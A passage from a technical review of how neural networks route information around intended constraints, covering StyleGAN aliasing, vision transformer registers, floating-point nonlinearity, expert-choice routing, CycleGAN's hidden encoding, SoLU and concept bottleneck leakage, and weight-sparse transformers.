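where I is the full range of brightness. Each extra 20 decibels (dB) means a typical difference ten times smaller. They then rebuilt the generator step by step, at 256×256 pixels:

| Change, added to those above it | Translation score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
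|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with an input that can be shifted | 16.23 dB | 4.79 |
| No noise inputs | 15.81 dB | 4.54 |
| Simpler generator | 19.47 dB | 5.21 |
| Margin around the image, better enlargement filters | 24.62 dB | 6.02 |
| Filtering around each nonlinear function | 30.60 dB | 6.35 |
| Filters that remove more fine detail in early layers | 43.90 dB | 4.78 |
| Learned shift and rotation of the input | 45.20 dB | 4.64 |
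| Separate filter settings for each layer | 63.01 dB | 4.62 |

Removing the noise inputs at the start made no measurable difference to the score while the generator still had other sources of position. Restoring them in the finished generator, where they were the only such source, lowered the score from 63.01 to 24.46 dB, which undid most of the repair.

At full resolution, the new generator, StyleGAN3, scored 61.69 dB, compared with 15.89 dB for StyleGAN2. The typical difference fell from about 16% of the brightness range to 0.08%, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image. FID improved slightly, from 3.79 to 3.67, and training took 42% more computing time. The filters had to weaken unwanted frequencies by more than 100 dB, a factor of 100,000 in amplitude.

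The repair applied only to the generator. Teeth still don't move correctly when a generated head turns, and Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator favours front teeth at certain pixels. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes bands in the skin of nearly every StyleGAN3 face examined.

### Whole-image information in background patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a token for each one, along with a class token that summarizes the image. Designers expected a patch token to describe mainly its own patch. Darcet et al. (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that large models use some patch tokens to store information about the whole image.

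Darcet and colleagues studied the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. Most of its patch tokens had vector lengths below 100, but 2.37% had lengths above 150. These outliers formed around layer 15 of 40, only after the first third of training, and mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens. A classifier could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% from an outlier. But it could identify the model of an aircraft in the picture 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token, 79.1% from an outlier and 87.3% from the class token.

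"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes that the outliers appear because the model needs somewhere to keep intermediate results and overwrites patches whose content is redundant. Training with a few registers (extra tokens that don't belong to any patch and are discarded at the end) removed the outliers from the patch tokens in all three kinds of model tested. With DINOv2, the score of a method that finds objects from the feature maps, without labels, rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

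Adding registers in this way means training a new model, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add one after training. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward blocks produced the outliers, much as a few feed-forward weights produce massive activations in language models. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy by about 20%. Moving their activations to an extra blank token cleared the outliers from the image without changing accuracy. In DINOv2, a classifier trained on that extra token recognized objects 84.5% of the time, the same rate as one trained on the original outliers. So the trained model relies on having an outlier, but the outlier can be outside the image.

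The original findings have held up, with some limits. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on the largest DINOv2 and found an even wider gap in position accuracy, 45.5% for ordinary tokens and 7.6% for outliers. They also found outliers in several small models, so size alone doesn't explain them. Transformers that process an image at several resolutions behave differently. In PVT-b2, for example, outliers gave lower accuracy than ordinary tokens for object recognition but 100% accuracy for position, which would happen if they always formed in the same place.

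Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause of the outliers an open question. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, propose that the outliers come from a shortcut rather than a lack of storage. In their account, the training objective usually depends only on the meaning of the whole image, and attention lets any patch collect information from all the others, so the network comes to use background patches as a shortcut for representing that meaning. Changing how the class token gathers information from patches improved their results on 12 benchmarks. The success of registers is consistent with both explanations, because a register could serve as spare storage or as a more convenient place for the shortcut.

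Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) offer a third, less convincing account in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*. They conclude that outliers carry texture and background while registers carry meaning. But they used a small DINOv2 and treated the 2.37% of its tokens with the largest norms as outliers, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in that model. Removing the five most active features from the registers changed the model's final representations by 48%, but removing the five least active changed them by 47%, so the changes are weak evidence of what those features represent.

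Some designers now use registers on purpose. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that gives each image in a sequence its own registers, exchanges information between images through them, and keeps them for later tasks.

### Nonlinear computation in a linear network

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix. A stack of such layers is equivalent to a single layer, because W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, and W₂W₁ is also a matrix. Networks therefore need a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between layers. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network without one that computed a nonlinear function anyway, because computer arithmetic is only approximately linear.

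In the common 32-bit number format, the smallest ordinary positive number, m, is about 10⁻³⁸. The format has a way to represent smaller numbers, but the software in this experiment switched it off for most operations and rounded them to zero. Near this limit, the order of an addition changes the result:

(2.5m − 1.6m) + m = 0 + m = m

(−1.6m + m) + 2.5m = 0 + 2.5m = 2.5m

The exact answer to both is 1.9m. Rounding small values to zero works like a threshold, and a threshold is a nonlinear function.

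To exploit this, Jakob Foerster of OpenAI scaled a network's activations down to about 10⁻³⁸ and trained it to recognize handwritten digits using evolution strategies, which estimates how to improve the parameters by trying random changes to them. The network reached over 99% accuracy on its training images and 96.7% on new ones, compared with 94% and 92% for the same linear network trained by ordinary gradient descent. Foerster changed both the scale and the training method, but a better training method alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since a truly linear classifier has little room to improve on 94%.

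Ordinary training would probably never have found this route, because standard software calculates gradients from the formulas for exact multiplication and addition, which leave out rounding. Foerster supplied the tiny scale and a search method that uses the computer's actual outputs. The experiment therefore shows that an optimizer can use a flaw in the arithmetic, but not that networks tend to do so without such help. *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025), a blog post, mentions later work that also trained networks with rounding as their only nonlinearity.

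Keeping activations at their usual size avoids the problem. Re-enabling denormal numbers would make the gap around zero about 8 million times smaller, but activations scaled down further would still reach it.

### Later tokens and expert-choice routing

The whole text is available during training, so a language model's attention layers use a mask that gives every later token a weight of zero. The mask doesn't apply to other parts of the model that compare tokens.

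Mixture-of-experts models replace a feed-forward block with many separate ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In the usual design, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores for that token, which can overload some experts and leave others idle. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes a fixed number of tokens, those with the highest scores for that expert, so all experts do the same amount of work.

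Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring of four tokens. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, it takes the first and second. If the third token were a different word with a score of 0.7, the expert would take the first and third instead. This would change the second token's output, even though the model is supposed to use that output to predict the third token.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the routing can carry. If each token goes to K of N experts on average and R = K/N, the capacity of one layer is more than

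K · log₂((1 − R) / R) bits per token

With 2 of 16 experts, this is 2 · log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits per layer. Nine such layers can carry about 50 bits, more than the roughly 15 needed to specify one token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with 2 billion parameters to test whether they use the route, which its capacity alone doesn't show. When each expert chose from groups of 512 tokens rather than 8,192, the loss dropped by about 10%, far more than they would expect from better routing. The drop disappeared when they shuffled the tokens among groups before the selection, so that a token no longer competed with its neighbours. This test uses the same logic as shuffling images in contrastive learning, and the evidence is similarly strong.

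The advantage is useless in practice because the later tokens don't exist yet when the model generates text, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues instead let tokens choose experts again and add a number to each expert's scores. They lower this number for experts that were overloaded in the previous batch and raise it for the rest. The numbers depend only on past batches, so they carry no information from later tokens.

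*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the original idea. Each expert takes any token whose score exceeds a threshold, which is a running average of the score needed for selection in earlier batches. In models with 575 million parameters, this gave a loss of 2.844, compared with 2.893 when tokens chose their experts. Expert-choice routing over 512,000 tokens at a time gave nearly the same loss, 2.843, even though the test used thresholds, which ruled out any help from later tokens. Most of the benefit of expert choice therefore doesn't depend on information leaking from later tokens.

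Small groups did worse. With groups of about 2,000 tokens, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 in the test. Sun, Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to noise rather than a leak, because the score needed for selection varies more in a small group. Wang and colleagues' results support this explanation. They saw no abnormal drop in loss with groups of 2,048 tokens, so the models seem to have made little use of the available capacity at that group size.

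### A photograph encoded in a map

CycleGAN learns to translate between two sets of images, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. They are trained to produce images that discriminators cannot distinguish from real ones, and to make G(F(x)) reproduce the original photograph x.

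These goals conflict because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so exact recovery should be impossible. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the recovered photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the roof was plain grey on the map. When they increased the contrast of the generated maps, a faint pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank.

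They then added noise to the maps. Random changes of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 altered the recovered photograph almost as much as any noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the recovery. Noise that varied smoothly over two or more pixels had little effect. The information was therefore mostly in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, too small to make the map look wrong.

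The encoded changes from two edits could also be added together. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph in one place, then separately in another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

Here the pressure came from the loss, which rewards any encoding that lets G recover x, whether or not a person can see it. Training adjusts both networks together, so G also gradually became more sensitive to faint patterns. As a result, Chu and colleagues could make G produce a photograph of their choice by imperceptibly adjusting the pixels of almost any map.

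They suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels to hold the missing details openly. Like register tokens, this would give the information a place of its own. They left testing the idea for later work.

### What failed in each case

A constraint can fail in the mathematics, the implementation or the designer's interpretation. If the mathematics fails, the network's equations don't have the expected property. If the implementation fails, the equations have the property, but it doesn't hold for finite images or rounded numbers. If only the interpretation fails, the network does what its equations specify, but the designer expected more than they guarantee.

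| Case | What designers expected | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-choice routing | No token's output depends on later tokens | The mathematics: the selection compares all tokens in a group |
| Noise inputs in StyleGAN2 | Fine detail moves with the object | The mathematics: each noise value belongs to a fixed pixel |
| Position from edges | The response to an object is the same everywhere | The implementation: the rule assumes an image without edges |
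| Aliasing in StyleGAN2 | Fine detail moves with the object | The implementation: a grid of pixels stands in for a continuous picture |
| Linear network | The output is a linear function of the input | The implementation: the number format rounds small values to zero |
| Vision transformers | A patch token describes its own patch | The interpretation: nothing in the architecture requires this |
| CycleGAN | A generated map contains only what a map shows | The interpretation: the loss only requires it to look like one |

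StyleGAN's droplets, if they do carry signal strength, also belong with the failures of interpretation, because instance normalization worked exactly as its formula specifies.

An engineer can catch a failure in the mathematics before training, for example by changing a later token and checking whether any earlier output changes. The same kind of test can catch a failure in the implementation, but only if it runs on the real code with the real image sizes and number format. The engineer may also need to repeat the test after training, because an effect that is negligible in a new network can grow, as the aliasing in StyleGAN2 did.

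Testing whether the constraint works can't reveal a failure of interpretation, because the constraint does work. Darcet and colleagues instead had to measure what individual tokens contained, and Chu and colleagues first noticed the problem because the recovered photographs were too accurate.

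## Layers designed to make models readable: SoLU and concept bottlenecks

Some designers constrain a network to make each number inside it stand for one recognizable thing, so that people can check what an output depends on. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to do this in language models by changing a single function. Concept bottleneck models go further and compute every prediction from scores for named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. In both designs, some information still got through in a form that people can't easily read.

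### Superposition and the SoLU function

The neurons of a feed-forward block are the numbers between its input and output matrices. Some have a clear meaning, such as a neuron Elhage and colleagues found in a one-layer model that is active on text in base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, so their values are hard to interpret.

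A likely explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction across several neurons. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the two results and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the sums for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer still detects both, but at half strength. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. But the first neuron's value depends on all three features, so a person can't read any one feature from that value.

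Elhage and colleagues wanted features to line up with single neurons. Their ordinary models used GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here are two vectors of length 4, one with a feature on a single neuron and one with a feature spread over four:

(4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0)

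(2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

SoLU can preserve almost all of the length of an activation vector concentrated on one neuron, while shrinking one spread across several neurons to a quarter of its length. Since later layers receive only a faint signal from a spread-out feature, training should favour putting each feature on one neuron.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalization directly after SoLU, because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. This restored almost all of the lost performance. Models with the new design, tested up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

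### What layer normalization restores

A feature with the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) shows one way this could have happened:

1. Softmax uses exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. The four values add up to about 6.17, so the weights are 0.44 and 0.06.
2. Multiplying by these weights gives (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06).
3. The mean of these values is 0.19, and each lies 0.25 from the mean, so the spread is 0.25.
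4. Layer normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1) again.

SoLU discourages features spread across many neurons by making them small, but the network can get around this because layer normalization scales them back up. In StyleGAN, normalization was itself the constraint, and the network got around it by producing a spike in its activations.

The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it always cancels:

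LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The exponential still favours large values. If a feature of size 4 on the first neuron is added to the same pattern, the input becomes (5, −1, 1, −1) and the output is (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58). The second and third neurons differed by 2 before and now differ by 0.01. A spread-out feature therefore passes at full strength only if no strong single-neuron feature is active. Elhage and colleagues proposed the same division into two tiers of features.

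They now believe that part of the recovery came from superposition being "smuggled through in smaller activations", and they regard the recovery as circumstantial evidence that superposition exists. However, the normalization may also have helped as they first intended, by making training easier. Dividing by a running average of the spread instead of each token's own spread could separate these explanations, because it would correct the general scale of the activations without bringing an individual faint pattern back to full size.

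### What the raters saw

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU may not account for the whole gain.

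The raters examined activations before the extra normalization, but the rest of the model receives them afterward. To compare the two, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After normalization, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text, as the arithmetic above predicts. However, the check covered only one neuron, and the researcher did not sort the examples blind.

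Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their ratings. They had hoped that a neuron's strong activations would indicate whether it has one meaning in general, not only when it is strongly active. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for designs like SoLU that aim to give large activations a single meaning. The ratings therefore probably overstate how much of the model became readable.

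### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into predicted concepts ĉ, and the second, f, predicts the label y from ĉ alone. People choose the concepts c. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of birds using 112 yes-or-no attributes. A user can read the predicted concepts, correct any that are wrong, and have f recompute the label.

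There are three common ways to train the two parts:

1. Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and f to predict the label from the true concepts.
2. Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions.
3. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimize the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a constant that the designer chooses.

| Training | Wrong species | X-ray grading error (lower is better) |
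|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Joint training closed most of the gap on birds. It also had a slightly lower concept prediction error than the others, 3.1% compared with 3.4%.

The concepts that f receives can be hard (0 or 1) or soft (a probability or another continuous score). According to *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, the most accurate models use soft concepts. A soft concept can express uncertainty, which is often useful, but it can also carry information unrelated to the concept.

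### Telling odd from even with two irrelevant concepts

Leakage is information in the predicted concepts beyond what the true concepts contain. For information about the label, one way to define it is

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ)

where H is the uncertainty about y in bits. The formula measures how much the predicted concepts reduce this uncertainty for someone who already knows the true ones.

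Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a case in which the true concepts are useless. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then froze it and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using g's two scores.

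The true concepts are (0, 0) for every image, so f should do no better than guessing. It was right 69% of the time. The leakage follows from the definition:

1. The true concepts never vary, so they leave the full uncertainty of one bit about whether a digit is odd.
2. A predictor that is wrong 31% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty, from the standard formula −0.31 log₂ 0.31 − 0.69 log₂ 0.69.
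3. The two scores therefore leak at least 0.11 bits per image.

Training g had nothing to do with odd and even numbers, so the label loss can't have put this information there. The scores contain it because g's confidence depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". For example, a 9 might score 0.02 and a 0 might score 0.0001, though both count as "no". Mahinpei and colleagues found that both scores were strongly correlated with the direction in which the images vary most. That direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

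Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this leak. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a version without 3s and 4s, and accuracy fell from 67.3% with soft concepts to 50.5% with hard ones.

Joint training can leak much more information, because the label loss then also shapes the scores. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two of them. When those two disagree, the label depends on the third, so the two alone allow at most 75% accuracy. The joint model exceeded 90%, and each of its two scores helped predict the missing concept.

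Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model a third score with no assigned concept, hoping it would hold the missing one. Registers are a similar addition to image transformers, and they cleared the outliers from the patches. The extra score didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, though, and the other two still leaked. A likely reason is that nothing in the loss rewarded keeping the missing information in the third score and out of the others.

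### How much a bottleneck can hold

A hundred hard concepts can take 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values, so they hold at most 100 bits. A hundred soft concepts stored as 16-bit numbers can hold up to 1,600 bits. Naming one of 200 bird species takes 7.6 bits, so even the hard bottleneck can carry far more information than the task requires.

Accurate hard concepts can leak less, because they can carry extra information only through their mistakes. If each of 100 concepts is wrong 3% of the time, the pattern of mistakes can still carry up to 0.19 bits per concept, or 19 bits in total, more than twice what is needed to identify the species. Reaching that limit would require training to arrange the mistakes perfectly, which is unlikely, but 97% concept accuracy doesn't rule out a large leak.

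Many concepts can also be informative without leaking. Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts, each of which recorded which side of a random plane an image fell on, and again predicted odd or even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The results in the hard column mean that high accuracy is poor evidence that a model's concepts are the right ones. They aren't leakage by the definition above, because the true values of the random concepts are themselves informative. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows more generally that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, it can probably still do so from random concepts once their number is proportional to the number of coordinates in the original representation. As a remedy, the paper proposes a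 tree of decisions, each with its own concepts. With m decisions, it would take m times as many random concepts to preserve the same information.

### Measuring leakage

Estimating I(y; ĉ | c) directly is hard when there are many continuous scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) introduced two simpler measures in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For concepts-task leakage, they take each concept in turn, subtract the information its true value gives about the label from the information its predicted score gives, and average the differences. For interconcept leakage, they take each pair of concepts and make the same subtraction with the information that one concept gives about the other.

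*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both to four kinds of model. A basic concept bottleneck had a concepts-task leakage of 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector, had 0.098. An energy-based model had only 0.002, but this was because it predicts the label from the image and hardly needs its concepts. A low score can therefore mean either that the bottleneck works or that the model bypasses it.

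Averages over single concepts and pairs can also miss information that appears only in combinations of many scores, much as changing one input at a time can miss the channel through normalization statistics. The conditional measure I(y; ĉ | c) covers combinations, but it is zero if the true concepts fully determine the label, whatever else the scores contain. The concepts nearly determine the label in Koh and colleagues' bird data, because they gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. Researchers therefore often study leakage by leaving out some of the concepts.

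A more direct test is to change parts of the input that shouldn't matter to a concept and check whether the model's prediction of that concept changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that many models fail this test.

### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the design. The concept loss requires each component of the representation to be able to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent the component from encoding other information. In principle, one component could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss.

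In one of their experiments, the model had to name the shape of simple objects in pictures from the Shapes3D data set. Its concepts covered other properties, such as the object's colour and size. A jointly trained concept bottleneck still named the shape correctly every time, so information about the shape must have passed through scores that were supposed to represent those other properties.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck, adds a third term to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, this term penalizes the squared distance between the component and a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The designer chooses a weight, γ, that sets the strength of the penalty. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the component still varies around its target by about 0.1, it can carry only 0.007 bits of extra information, according to the formula for a noisy signal.

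The table compares this remedy with ordinary models and with a design that rounds its concepts to 0 or 1. "Extra information" concerns selected properties outside the concept list, which in Shapes3D are the colours of the floor and wall. It is the share of the uncertainty about these properties that the representation removes, beyond what the true concepts explain.

| Model | Shapes3D accuracy | Shapes3D extra information | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 extra information | Birds accuracy | Birds extra information |
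|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 100.0% | 45.5% | 72.1% | 19.8% | 77.4% | 3.8% |
| Concept bottleneck | 100.0% | 18.1% | 73.8% | 18.5% | 77.6% | 3.8% |
| Rounded concepts | 29.7% | 18.4% | 68.9% | 18.2% | 75.5% | 3.9% |
| Minimal bottleneck, low γ | 100.0% | 2.5% | 72.4% | 18.0% | 78.3% | 3.4% |
| Minimal bottleneck, high γ | 30.1% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 17.6% | 73.5% | 2.4% |

With a high γ, accuracy on Shapes3D fell to 30.1%, as it should with a real bottleneck when the concepts don't describe the shape. With a low γ, the model lost almost all information about the floor and wall colours but still classified every shape correctly. The measure was nearly zero only because it tracked those colours instead of the shape.

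On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the strictest version lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and barely reduced the extra information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images. The remedy is also a penalty in the loss rather than a structural constraint, so training still balances leakage against accuracy. Rounding is a structural constraint, but it applies only to what f receives, so the unrounded representation contains as much extra information as before.

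The claim that there was never a bottleneck is strongest for joint training. With independent training, f learns only from true concepts, so it never learns to use any other information the scores may contain. Joint training still restricts a model somewhat. Koh and colleagues trained bird classifiers on pictures in which each species had its own type of background, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network was wrong 62.7% of the time, while the joint and independent bottleneck models were each wrong 48.2% of the time.

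Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the useful information in soft concepts. They ran g many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each prediction to 0 or 1, and averaged the results. Accuracy on the digits stayed at 50.2%, so the leak didn't return. On artificial data where uncertainty about a concept was a real clue to the label, accuracy rose from 51.9% with ordinary rounding to 95.2%. They tested the method only on simple data. Each average is also a number between 0 and 1, like a soft concept, so it could leak information near a concept's boundary.

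### What leakage does to corrections

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who replaces predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when the expert corrected all ten concepts, as expected, since f had learned from true concepts. But in a joint model with a low weight on the concept loss, inserting the true concepts made the grades slightly less accurate.

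Correcting a concept score can make the output wrong. Suppose the output is the sum of the concept scores and should be 1 because a concept is present, but g gives that concept a score of 0. Joint training may have raised another score by 1 to compensate, so the total is correct. If an expert then changes the first score to 1, the total becomes 2.

A correction can also delete useful information. If a score of 0.62 means "probably a red wing" and its exact value also hints at the species, replacing it with 1 removes the hint. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts could increase the error of ordinary concept bottlenecks on photographs. With corrections, their own models performed best at low and medium γ, especially when some concepts stayed uncorrected. Good results therefore didn't require removing all the leakage. A higher γ increased the gain from corrections only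 when many concepts were corrected.

### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If the input contains information about the label that the concepts lack, a model without leakage can't use it and must be less accurate. Few people will accept a large loss of accuracy, so a practical model needs some leakage.

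Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage requires a representation with a part for each concept and a remainder, R. Correcting a concept replaces its part and leaves R unchanged. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that R contains all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The second, localization, is that each concept's information about the label is in that concept's own part.

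A change to the training loss encourages sufficiency. The designer adds a term, L_int, that measures the label loss after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. After the replacement, f receives the true concepts c and the remainder R. If f is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is H(y | c, R).
2. This equals H(y | c) − I(y; R | c).
3. Training can't change H(y | c), which depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising I(y; R | c), the useful information in the remainder.

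There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where it already is should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one experiment, an ordinary network trained without a concept loss while the true concepts overwrote 22 of its neurons. These neurons came to predict their concepts fairly well, ranking a random positive example above a random negative one about 81% of the time. This supports the idea, but it is only indirect evidence that a concept's information isn't also stored elsewhere.

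The main test used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid model, with 500 unlabelled activations besides its concept scores, was trained with a strong weight on L_int. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also gained more from corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the models' most important inputs, the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01. From this and the concept accuracy, the paper concludes that common measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable, and that the usual objection can't be tested until critics define interpretability.

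The evidence is good for accuracy and corrections but weaker for interpretability. The five largest weights reveal little about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. Given the difference in accuracy, the hybrid must also have been right where the independent model was wrong on at least a quarter of the pictures, most likely because of the unlabelled activations. A user who reads only the concepts would miss what decided many of those cases. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage offers no fuller explanation when its concepts are incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But a strict model's explanation covers everything f uses, even when the model's answer is wrong.

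The paper compares its approach to sparse autoencoders, which are used to find readable features in an already trained language model. Researchers using sparse autoencoders expect other information to remain in the model and focus on locating each concept well enough to change it.

### Partial corrections

The defence already notes that benign leakage alone doesn't make corrections work, because the result also depends on f. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, October 2026) proves that corrections can do an arbitrarily large amount of harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired. This can happen because a correction changes a concept but not the remainder, so f can receive a combination unlike anything in its training data.

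L_int also covers only the case in which an expert corrects every concept, while real users will usually correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore added another term, L_mono. During training, it corrects one more concept at random and penalizes any increase in the label loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

They trained hybrid models on 80 different selections of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. With L_int, correcting them all lowered the loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding L_mono reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed close to 78% throughout, although using both terms made the concept predictions slightly less accurate than in the original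 model.

The 51.4% figure counts any rise in the average loss, however small, so the problem is less serious than it sounds. The largest rise along the way averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both terms. The models also did worse when the selected concepts left out more information about the species, so a better list of concepts would probably help.

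## How far a safety property can rest on architecture

Some safety claims rest on a network's architecture instead of on what the network has learned. If such a claim is true, it holds for every setting of the parameters, so engineers can rely on it before training starts and without understanding the finished model. Here are four:

- Part of a model can't see some input. A lender, for example, might leave applicants' ethnicity out of the data its model receives.
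- Every decision passes through concepts that people can read, as in a concept bottleneck.
- Most of the weights are zero, so people can trace the few connections behind an output.
- A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token, so long reasoning has to appear as text.

Concept bottlenecks often leak information, and SoLU made only some neurons readable. Sparse weights and limited computation, which restrict how a network calculates, have worked somewhat better.

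### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which should reduce superposition.

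They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of components and their connections) that could do it with every other component fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code about equally well.

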